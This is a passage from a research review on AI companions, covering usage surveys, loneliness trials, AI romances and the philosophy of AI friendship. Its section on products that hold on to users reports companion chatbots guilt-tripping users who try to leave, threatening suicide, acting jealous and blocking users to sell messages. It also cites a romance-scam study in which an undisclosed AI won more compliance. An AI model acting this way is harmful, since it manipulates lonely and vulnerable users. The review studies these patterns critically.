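He compares humanity's position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* draws the opposite lesson, noting that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse as their class lost power, and that most other people came to live better. The critic argues that a peaceful decline in humans' relative power could be good if AIs have interests that matter morally. The argument relies on laws continuing to protect people after they can no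 longer defend themselves. Another reader asked whether chimpanzees could have established a law that kept humans out of their habitat.

### Would AI friends warn people?

If developers solve the alignment problem and your AI friend wants what is good for you, it would notice if you were losing touch with people and tell you. It could also warn you that ordinary voters were losing influence. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it will be enough.

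He thinks people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with a world war. Clickbait is a smaller example. The people who make it and the people who watch it may both know it is a waste of time, but anyone who makes something better gets fewer views. Giving each of them an honest AI adviser would not change that. A company that sells AI companions could face a similar problem. If its companion kept encouraging users to go and see their friends, some users might switch to a rival that didn't.

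The same worry appears in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS that many people feel powerless over gradual disempowerment because solving it would take all of society.

Friendship may be one of the easier cases, though, because an AI's advice can help one person even if nobody else receives it. A lonely man whose AI tells him to ring his brother can do so, while someone who learns that a war is coming can do almost nothing alone. But people may not reward an AI for this kind of advice. According to The Decoder, the affected users in Anthropic's study initially rated their conversations favourably. A company that trained its models on such ratings could easily train them to stop giving it.

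It isn't always clear what a loyal AI should advise. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that alignment has to cover the relationships people form with AI. It describes some users of AI companions who report relief from loneliness and even help in resisting suicide, and others who report a dependence that resembles an unhealthy human relationship. An AI that simply did what its user asked could make that dependence worse.

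Governments might not allow AIs that are fully loyal to their users. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but Duvenaud expects governments to also block help with organising a really effective protest. Officials might then have AIs that did whatever they said, while everyone else had restricted versions. A restricted companion could still be kind and funny, and its user might never discover which subjects it avoided.

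Duvenaud proposes that people track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen citizens' ability to organise and learn how to steer civilisation deliberately. None of these measures would stop people from having AI friends. He thinks humans have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating, and that AI could eventually make coordination much easier, for example by enforcing agreements between countries. He thinks much depends on whether that happens before humans lose the influence they would need to shape those agreements, and he doesn't know whether it will.

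## How people have used AI companions so far

Estimates of the share of American teenagers who have used AI for company or emotional support range from 12% to 72%, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Many people have tried an AI companion, but far fewer talk to one every day, think of one as a girlfriend or boyfriend, or prefer one to people.

### Counting the users

The 72% figure comes from the Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The questionnaire described AI companions as digital friends or characters to text or talk with, and teenagers could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT if they used them that way. By this definition, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. The Pew Research Center instead asked teenagers what they used chatbots for, and reported in February 2026 that 12% had used them for emotional support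 or advice. A teenager who had chatted with a fictional character once for fun could count towards the 72% but not the 12%.

In another 2025 survey, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites this as evidence that such relationships are increasingly common. But including "someone they knew" can greatly inflate the figure. If 1% of students had had such a relationship and each student knew about the love lives of 20 others, then 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%, would say yes. The true rate could also be much higher than 1%, since teenagers may keep these relationships secret.

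Surveys of adults vary for similar reasons. Chen and Hiniker also cite a survey in which 71% of British and American adults had some experience with "AI companions or chatbots", a category that seems to include people who have used ChatGPT only for practical tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

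The best-known recent figures on romantic use come from a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% said they regularly interacted with chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. The institute says an exact rate is hard to establish. Online surveys of young adults can badly overstate rare behaviour because some people click through without reading. In one such survey, which Pew ran as a test in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

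Flirting with a chatbot also differs from being in a relationship with one. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 331 continuing users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. About 42% described a supportive companion and 41% a tool or assistant, but only 3.6% described a romantic or intimate partner. Some may have been too embarrassed to say so, but these were committed users who had all been on the app for over a month before the study began.

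Fewer surveys ask whether people prefer AI. PsyPost describes one that asked adults who had used AI chat technologies designed to simulate romantic partners whether AI could substitute for real relationships. In a 2025 report from Brigham Young researchers, 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner, and 21% of those, or about 4% of all adults, agreed that they preferred talking to AI over talking to a real person. Among the teenagers in the Common Sense survey who used companions, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends.

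The interests of the organizations behind these surveys also matter. The Institute for Family Studies, which worked on the Wheatley report, aims to strengthen marriage and may be inclined to see AI romance as a serious threat. Match Group, which owns dating apps, surveyed about 1,000 American singles in 2026 and concluded that they wanted AI to help with dating but saw no substitute for human connection.

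### When companies took companions away

Replika's removal of erotic chat in 2023 showed how attached some users had become. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Within days, the company removed erotic chat, even for people who had paid for a romantic partner. Users on Reddit described grief like that of losing a human partner, and the forum's moderators pinned suicide hotline numbers to the top of the page. In March, the company restored erotic chat for people who had joined before February.

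The second case involved GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Some users mourned it, and others complained about losing a tool they relied on for writing or work. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, but removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

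People have also mourned much simpler products. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions the ceremonies Japanese owners held for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repairs ended, and the 2013 protests when Electronic Arts closed a virtual pet game. Grief therefore shows that an attachment was real, but not that it had replaced an attachment to a person.

Some users try to preserve a companion when its model changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions telling the new version how to behave, or who move their companion to another company's chatbot. They seem to regard the companion as a character that can survive a change of software. But after each update, a 20-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study wondered whether her companion was still himself or a different model that had inherited his memories.

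### Do companions make people less lonely?

The most encouraging trial results come from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reported in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* They recruited about 1,100 people online, who rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. One group also talked daily to an AI companion. Its members' loneliness fell by an average of 16 points over the week, and from day to day they were on average 14 points less lonely than people with no companion.

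But the comparison group only filled in the ratings. Any pleasant daily task might have made people feel better, and people who have spent a week with a companion may guess what the researchers hope to hear.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used a tougher comparison in a study of 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

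Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing. A brief improvement in mood could also explain much of De Freitas and colleagues' result, since asking people how lonely they feel today may partly measure how cheerful they are.

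Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain its failure. Li suggested in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the students needed to give support as well as receive it. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. The psychologist Nicholas Epley gave Fortune (2026) a different explanation, that people who talk to a chatbot don't feel that another person knows them.

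A simpler explanation is that the human partners could become real friends. The students had met their partners briefly in the laboratory before texting, and a third of this group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to social events. The trial compared Sam with a friendship that researchers had arranged, an option most lonely people don't have. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, and Dunn thinks AI companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

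The four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) was much larger, with 981 participants who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end but socialised slightly less with other people. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using it caused either change.

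People assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on it. Voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text ones, though this advantage shrank among heavy users.

People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this finding drew the most attention. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. Someone having a lonely month has more time and more reason to chat, so the correlation would probably appear even if chatbots had no effect.

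*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games every day for three weeks, and found that Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. People assigned a companion in a study may be much less likely to become attached to it than people who seek one out.

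### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among those who continued, the number whose descriptions included companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers allowed for their original reasons for using the app. Some people apparently start using chatbots for entertainment and later use them for companionship.

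People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. These relationships were small. Each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being through less time with people, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

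Zhang and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between AI companions and lower well-being. After they accounted for time with people, intensive use was still associated with well-being 0.06 standard deviations lower, more than twice the amount that reduced contact explains. This remaining link was not statistically significant, which makes it uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero.

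The study can't establish displacement either, because it measured time with people only once, at the end. Someone whose best friend moved away during the year might have seen fewer people and then turned to the app. The researchers adjusted for participants' well-being at the start, but couldn't adjust for their social life at that point. They also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used a standard statistical correction for this, but it can't remove bias from things they didn't measure.

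A randomised trial is better suited to this question, and Jiaming Jiang and colleagues ran one in 2026 on AI companions and real-life romance. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), the trial found that, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion takes time and energy away from relationships with people. If this holds up, companions do cause some displacement, though perhaps not for everyone.

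### How an AI romance develops

Chen and Hiniker's two papers draw on interviews with the same 16 people, who had begun romances with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, such as the first romantic conversation or a quarrel. Six had formed these relationships with general chatbots not built for romance, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

The relationships typically began when something was missing or going wrong in the person's life. Some people had no friends nearby, had troubled families or were struggling with a human partner. Others were anxious about exams or curious after seeing a TikTok video. The relationships deepened because the companion was always available and required little in return. Several participants were relieved that they no longer had to burden their friends with their problems. One woman's chats grew from about two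 hours a day to nearly all her waking hours.

Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companion, often after an update or a memory failure. Seven broke up with it, and five of them later went back. One man returned after about a year because he was lonely. Others left when they no longer needed it. One woman, who had started using hers after a break-up with a human boyfriend, deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends.

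Some participants thought their AI relationship had improved their human ones. A 21-year-old said her companion had given her the confidence to approach people at college, where she made many good friends. Others became less interested in human partners. One woman had less desire to talk to her boyfriend, whom she called the "biggest victim" of her AI relationship. Another felt she had already experienced ideal love and could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, as long as it didn't harm her.

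A study of 16 people can show that something happens and suggest why, but not how often it happens. Four of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study (25%) said things suggesting that their companion might one day join them in the physical world or after death. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of young people with AI partners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. But Chen and Hiniker recruited them through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so people who had tried an AI partner briefly and lost interest were unlikely to volunteer.

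### Products that hold on to their users

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* looks at what the chatbots wrote. Many ended almost every message with a question, which made it hard to find a natural place to stop. Some seemed to need looking after. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began reassuring it. One woman's companion sent notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking why she wasn't with it instead.

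In the worst case, an AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end their relationship. Another user had based the companion on a possessive man in a novel the woman hadn't read. She said the threat had left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and maintain relationships. In the clearest example, one woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she quickly used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue in *Cruel companionship* that companies can exploit lonely users by designing companions to maximise engagement.

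But researchers can't tell from transcripts what the developers intended. A model may keep asking questions because raters liked them, and may act jealous because the novels in its training data contain many jealous lovers. Developers can reduce such behaviour, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in the versions of their model that avoided relationships. Some companions in Chen and Hiniker's study pushed users towards other people. DeepSeek's chatbot spent three or four days gently turning down an 18-year-old who had declared her love for it, telling her to love someone in the real world. She found this painful and kept asking until it agreed.

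More systematic evidence comes from a 2025 audit of six major companion apps, in which De Freitas and colleagues found that five used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave. The companions made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. In experiments, such messages increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. But people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the tactics also made them more likely to want to quit the app. A company that judges its design by chat length could therefore lose users.

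Even a well-behaved AI companion is hard to leave because the relationship has no natural end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that AI companions don't grow old, move away or lose interest. It suggests that developers could build in an ending, as the makers of some Tamagotchi toys did in 2004 by letting a well-raised pet find a mate and leave.

### Instead of people, or as well as people?

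Heavy users of AI companions tend to be lonelier than other people, partly because lonely people are more likely to start using them. Suppose that 20% of people are lonely, and that 30% of lonely people use companions compared with 10% of everyone else. About 43% of users would then be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users, even if companions had no effect on loneliness. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants, for example, were lonely before they started using companions and lost interest when their lives improved.

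Most users of AI companions still socialize with people. In the Common Sense survey, 80% of teenagers who used companions spent more time with their real friends than with the companions. When Zhang and colleagues' study began, 59% of participants were in a romantic relationship. Most people seem to use companions in addition to their social life, and some of the time they spend on them may otherwise have gone to television or games.

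AI companions can do harm even when people use them alongside a human relationship. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that most of the young adults who regularly used romantic chatbots while in a relationship had not fully told their partner about it. It also links such use to less stable relationships and worse communication. *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026) found that users stayed satisfied with their human relationship even as it became less stable. A companion might comfort someone enough to stop them from fixing or leaving a bad relationship, but it is just as possible that people in shaky relationships are more likely to look for comfort elsewhere.

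Users' friends and partners may lose company too, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a survey of users would miss that loss.

The people who have become most attached to AI companions so far mostly went looking for one or found that it met a need. The trials included many people who hadn't been looking for one, and few of them kept using it. In the UBC study, very few of the students who had texted Sam, a free research chatbot, for two weeks kept doing so after the study ended. Sam lacked the voices, pictures and notifications of commercial apps, so a better product might have kept more of them. But to replace most people's friends, an AI companion would have to win over people like these students.

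## Does it matter that the other party is a machine?

Many people who enjoy talking to a chatbot would still rather have a human friend, even one with less patience and a worse memory. They often explain this by saying that an AI's friendship isn't real. This can mean several things, and better technology would address some of these complaints but not others.

### What people think is missing

The simplest complaint, which Turkle also made about robots, is that an AI has no feelings. When a friend says she is sorry about your father's death, you take her words as a sign of what she feels. The same words from a program are not a sign of feeling if the program feels nothing.

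Feelings also help people predict one another. In the discussion under *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, a commenter imagined hiding from an authoritarian government. The commenter would ask for shelter from Josie, an old human friend, because her kindness comes from much the same emotions as their own. They wouldn't ask Mark12, an AI that had been just as kind and just as much fun, because they couldn't know what rules it ultimately followed, and an update could change it overnight. The worry about updates would apply even to a conscious AI if a company could rewrite it. Users of Replika and GPT-4o have already had companions change or disappear even though they hadn't quarrelled.

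People also complain that the AI did not choose them. A human friend could have spent the evening with someone else, but a companion app is available to anyone who opens an account. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that we value a friend's good intentions partly because the friend has chosen us and given us a special place in their world. Developers could train an AI to be choosier, but one of Barnett's commenters objected that this would only imitate independence, since the AI would be choosy in order to please its user.

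Human affection isn't always a free choice either. Parents don't choose their children and would have loved a different baby just as much, yet few people think less of parental love for that reason. It seems to be enough that once parents know their child, they wouldn't swap them for another. An AI with ten years of memories of one user might develop a similar attachment, although the same model would be just as devoted to millions of other people.

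Another complaint is that an AI sacrifices nothing by giving you its attention. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the psychologist Desmond Ong, who says he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it will stay with him for as long as he needs. A friend who does that gives up a night's sleep, which someone who didn't care about you would be unlikely to do. Because the AI makes no such sacrifice, you can't judge from its patience how much you matter to it.

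The last objection is about social status. The commenter who observed that the chess computer Deep Blue has none compared AIs to athletes who take drugs. The commenter thought people would see an AI's abilities as an unfair advantage and would keep AIs out of human contests for status. Chess supports this, since fans still follow the human champions even though computers have been far stronger than any human for about two decades.

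But people can enjoy someone's company without admiring them. A companion's standing matters more when their affection brings status. Other people may be impressed that a talented and popular woman loves you, but probably not that your AI does, since they could get the same affection by subscribing.

Standing can also change. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that being a person is a status that communities grant for practical reasons. Courts can seize a ship and treat it as the defendant when its owners are out of reach, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a family spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor. A community could give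 AIs standing in this way, but the first complaint would remain because the community couldn't give them feelings.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked a more general version of the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. You would choose your experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were really writing a great novel or making a friend.

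Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. He thought we also want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody designed for us. If he was right, even a perfect imitation of friendship would lack something people want.

People might also refuse simply because plugging in means leaving the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along by mistake and could now leave. When he told them that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% stayed. Even when he told them they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half stayed.

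Dan Weijers, another philosopher, published a further test in 2014. In a version close to Nozick's, 84% of participants rejected the machine. Weijers then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and now had to settle in one of them. The stranger was already used to both. A little over half of the participants recommended the machine.

So a good part of the refusal seems to come from attachment to the life people already have. Attachment doesn't explain all of it, because nearly half of Weijers's participants still recommended reality to a stranger whose best experiences had mostly come from the machine. However, people may recommend things to strangers that they would not do themselves.

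This attachment could favour either human or AI companions. It now favours humans, because nearly every adult grew up with human friends. But someone whose best friend since the age of six has been an AI would be frightened of giving up that friend. Barnett's story of a friend who turns out to be a robot gets much of its force from the same attachment.

The comparison with Nozick's experience machine is imperfect. Someone with an AI companion can close the app and have dinner with their family, so they give up much less than Nozick's volunteer would, which should make an AI companion easier to accept. But they also can't forget that their companion is an AI, whereas people in the machine would forget that they were in it.

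### Can a robot be a friend?

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher used Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who admire each other and wish each other well for their own sake. Few people doubt that a robot could be useful or entertaining. The dispute is about the third and deepest kind of friendship, which seems to require that the friends care about each other.

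Danaher replied that we infer a human friend's feelings from how the friend behaves over time and never observe them directly. He argued that if a robot behaved just as consistently, it would be arbitrary to demand more of it than we demand of people.

Prvulovich answers that we have evidence besides behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that a human can have feelings, so it is reasonable to think other humans do too. We also know that language models work by predicting text, and he thinks this is very unlikely to produce feelings. Similarly, a theatre audience doesn't believe an actor is really grieving, however convincingly she weeps, because they know she is acting.

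An AI's affectionate words, like an actor's, are weak evidence of feeling. A model trained on millions of love letters would write tenderly whether or not it felt anything. But this doesn't show that it feels nothing. Describing the brain as cells exchanging electrical signals also makes feelings sound unlikely, even though people have them.

Other defenders of AI friendship require less of a friend. Weijers and his colleague Nick Munn argue that a friend needs good intentions towards you but not feelings. Prvulovich objects that a nurse or teacher can have good intentions towards you without being your friend. Another philosopher, Nancy Jecker, draws on African traditions in which someone is a person because of how they take part in relationships. Prvulovich replies that how we describe an action depends on the mind behind it. Someone who drops their wallet by accident, for example, has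 not been generous to whoever finds it.

Accepting these objections doesn't require believing that friends must be biological. A commenter on Barnett's essay thought a human brain copied onto a computer could be a true friend, but a language model never could, because its apparent emotions have a completely different origin.

Hendrik Kempt, who is optimistic about AI friendship, says the philosophical debate hardly matters to people who already see an AI as their friend. Prvulovich answers that such people could be wrong, as Othello was when he trusted Iago. That is a fair point about what friendship is, but whether AI comes to dominate social life depends on whom people trust and spend time with, even if they are wrong about the friendship.

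### Kind words with and without a label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested how labels change the effect of comforting messages. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label. They felt more heard by the AI's replies, but less heard by replies they believed came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate.

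Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran the four experiments mentioned earlier, in which 556 people compared replies from ChatGPT with replies from humans. In two of them, the researchers randomly decided whether to reveal the source of each reply.

| Human writers | Raters | AI's lead in compassion, source hidden | AI's lead, source shown | AI reply judged better, source hidden | AI reply judged better, source shown |
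|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs selected for their empathy | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Trained crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

The leads are measured in points on a five-point scale. Showing raters the source of each reply removed a little over half of the AI's lead, but the AI still scored higher. Its lead was larger for replies to bad news than for replies to good news. However, the raters were judging replies meant for somebody else, and a person with a real problem might care more about who was comforting them.

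Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested people who had asked for the comfort themselves. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a reply that an AI had written. Those who were told that it came from a human found it more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings afterwards, than the others did.

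The difference was modest, at 0.34 standard deviations in one of the main studies. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human had written the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. For a university class, Zhao (2025) repeated this study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, using 272 participants and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. With so few participants, the increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign that a newer model had made the label matter less.

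Rubin and colleagues also examined which kinds of empathy people valued less when replies were labelled as AI-written. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, they had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding the person, sharing their feelings or caring about them. The label had almost no effect on ratings of the replies about understanding, but it lowered ratings of the other two kinds. People apparently accept that a machine can understand them but doubt that it can care, as we would expect from the complaint about feelings.

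Some of the penalty probably comes from ordinary distrust of machines. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that was supposedly written by a human, an AI, or a human with an AI's help. They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the "AI" advice and 0.28 more reliable. An adviser doesn't need feelings to be reliable, so a lack of feelings can't explain the gap in reliability.

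Advice from a human with an AI's help did no better than advice from an AI alone. Similarly, Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected a human had used AI to write their reply thought it less empathic. Zhao found no clear sign of this effect and wondered whether people now mind such help less. If they do still mind, kind messages from humans, such as condolence letters, could lose some of their value as more people use AI to write them, while visits would be less affected.

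### What people choose

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate an AI's words more highly. The clearest example is *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In its first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true.

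Participants picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and better at making them feel heard. The AI's lead was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 points when crisis responders and people selected for their empathy wrote them.

In the fourth study, 148 people described six experiences of their own and said whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. They knew they would receive real replies to two of the six. They chose a human 58% of the time, and they again rated the AI's replies slightly higher.

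These preferences are mild. In the second study, 196 students each made 20 choices, and 69% of them chose the human deck more than ten times. We would expect the same result if every student had a 58% chance of picking the human deck each time, so it doesn't show that most students were loyal to humans and a minority to AI. Wenger and colleagues found almost no consistent differences between students. Differences between people were clearer in the fourth study, where they were asking for comfort about their own lives, so preferences may be firmer when more is at stake.

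Wenger and colleagues' results also complicate the complaint that an AI's attention takes no effort. Participants thought the AI put more effort into its replies than the humans did. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how thorough the reply was. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an empathy rating about 1 point higher for a human reply and 0.6 points higher for an AI reply. People value effort more from a human, but ordinary human replies don't show much of it.

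Rubin and colleagues' final studies provide better evidence that people value human attention for itself. The researchers offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, and many chose to wait. Writing better won't help an AI compete for the participants who, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, without getting any reply.

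### Closeness and trust

The experiment on closeness by Kleinert and colleagues, described earlier, came somewhat closer to friendship than a single comforting message does. It had 492 German students follow a standard procedure for making strangers feel close, in which two people answer increasingly personal questions. The human partners and the AI, Google's PaLM 2, had written their answers in advance, so neither could react to what the students said.

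When the researchers described every partner as human, the AI's answers to the personal questions made students feel closer to their partners than the human answers did (4.48 against 3.85 on the nine-point scale). In small talk, the difference was not significant. The AI wrote more about emotions, relationships and itself, and students felt closer to partners who did this. The most treasured memory it described was invented. The human partners may have held back because revealing something painful to a stranger risks embarrassment.

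The 0.45-point drop in closeness when the partner was labelled as AI is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students also wrote about 8% less when they believed their partner was an AI. The paper's title says that AI beats humans "only when labelled as human", but the statistical test of that claim was inconclusive.

Students who believed their partner was an AI still grew closer to it, by 1.03 points during the main questions, compared with 1.21 for students who believed their partner was human. About 0.27 points of the final gap must therefore have existed before those questions began. People seem to feel less close to an AI at first, but then grow closer to it almost as fast as to a person, at least for a quarter of an hour.

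Kleinert and colleagues also tried to measure trust with a game played for money, but nearly half of the students sent their partner the maximum amount, which left little room to detect differences. Gilad Gressel and colleagues ran a tougher, week-long test for their study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Participants exchanged messages with human operators and an AI without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request at the end, compared with 18% for the humans. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an AI can keep its advantage for at least a week when people don't know it is an AI.

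An AI that hides that it is an AI avoids the label penalty. It could gain a lot of influence that way, but only while it stayed hidden, which would be hard for a companion that someone lives with for years.

### Could a preference for humans stop near-total dominance?

In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, showing the source reduced the AI's share of wins from 68% to 57% in one case and from 74% to 62% in the other. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, as in the earlier model of the human premium, each drop is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. By this rough estimate, an AI would have to win 97% or 98% of comparisons with the source hidden to win 95% with it shown. The label therefore makes near-total dominance only slightly harder. Most of the difficulty is in raising the AI's share from about 70% to 95% even with the source hidden.

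The premium looks larger when people have to choose before reading anything. In Wenger and colleagues' third study, which used replies from the same collection as Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants chose the AI only 38% of the time. The AI won about 71% of comparisons when the source was hidden, so this is a shift of almost 0.9 standard deviations. With the same shift, the AI would have to win more than 99% of hidden comparisons to be chosen 95% of the time. This estimate is crude because the two studies asked different people different questions, but it suggests that reluctance to try an AI is a bigger obstacle than disappointment with it afterwards.

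Both estimates are about messages from strangers, who have the least to offer beyond their words. Your sister, by contrast, shares your childhood and might drive over to see you. None of these experiments compared an AI with someone the participant already loved, and the human premium is probably much larger there. Conversely, none tested an AI the participant had known for years.

Familiarity might reduce the premium. If people choose humans partly because they expect little from an AI, good experiences should change their minds. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which experience with AI reduced people's aversion to it. But Wenger and colleagues' participants had up to 20 chances to discover that they liked the AI's replies, and they still chose the human deck more often overall. A study would have to follow the same people for months to find out whether the preference lasts.

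There is little sign so far of a difference between generations. Given the same situations, adults averaging 37 years old chose the human deck 57% of the time, and students averaging 19 chose it 58%. Zhao's participants were much older than Rubin and colleagues', and the label mattered slightly more to them, but the two studies also used different models. Even the students were nearly adults when ChatGPT appeared. The experiments on Nozick's machine suggest that the people to watch are children who are making their first friends now.

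Beliefs about the AI's mind may matter more than age. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* mentions an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring AI found it more trustworthy and empathic. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, most gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences, and more frequent users tended to give it a higher chance. Using ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who see one may use it more. Neither study tested whether believing an AI is conscious makes people less bothered by the AI label.

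Believing that an AI is conscious would answer the complaint that it has no feelings to give, but it would make the complaint about choice more serious. Building a conscious AI to love someone might be a form of slavery, as one of Barnett's readers worried, and some people would find that harder to live with than a machine that felt nothing.

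## Do people want a partner who resists them?

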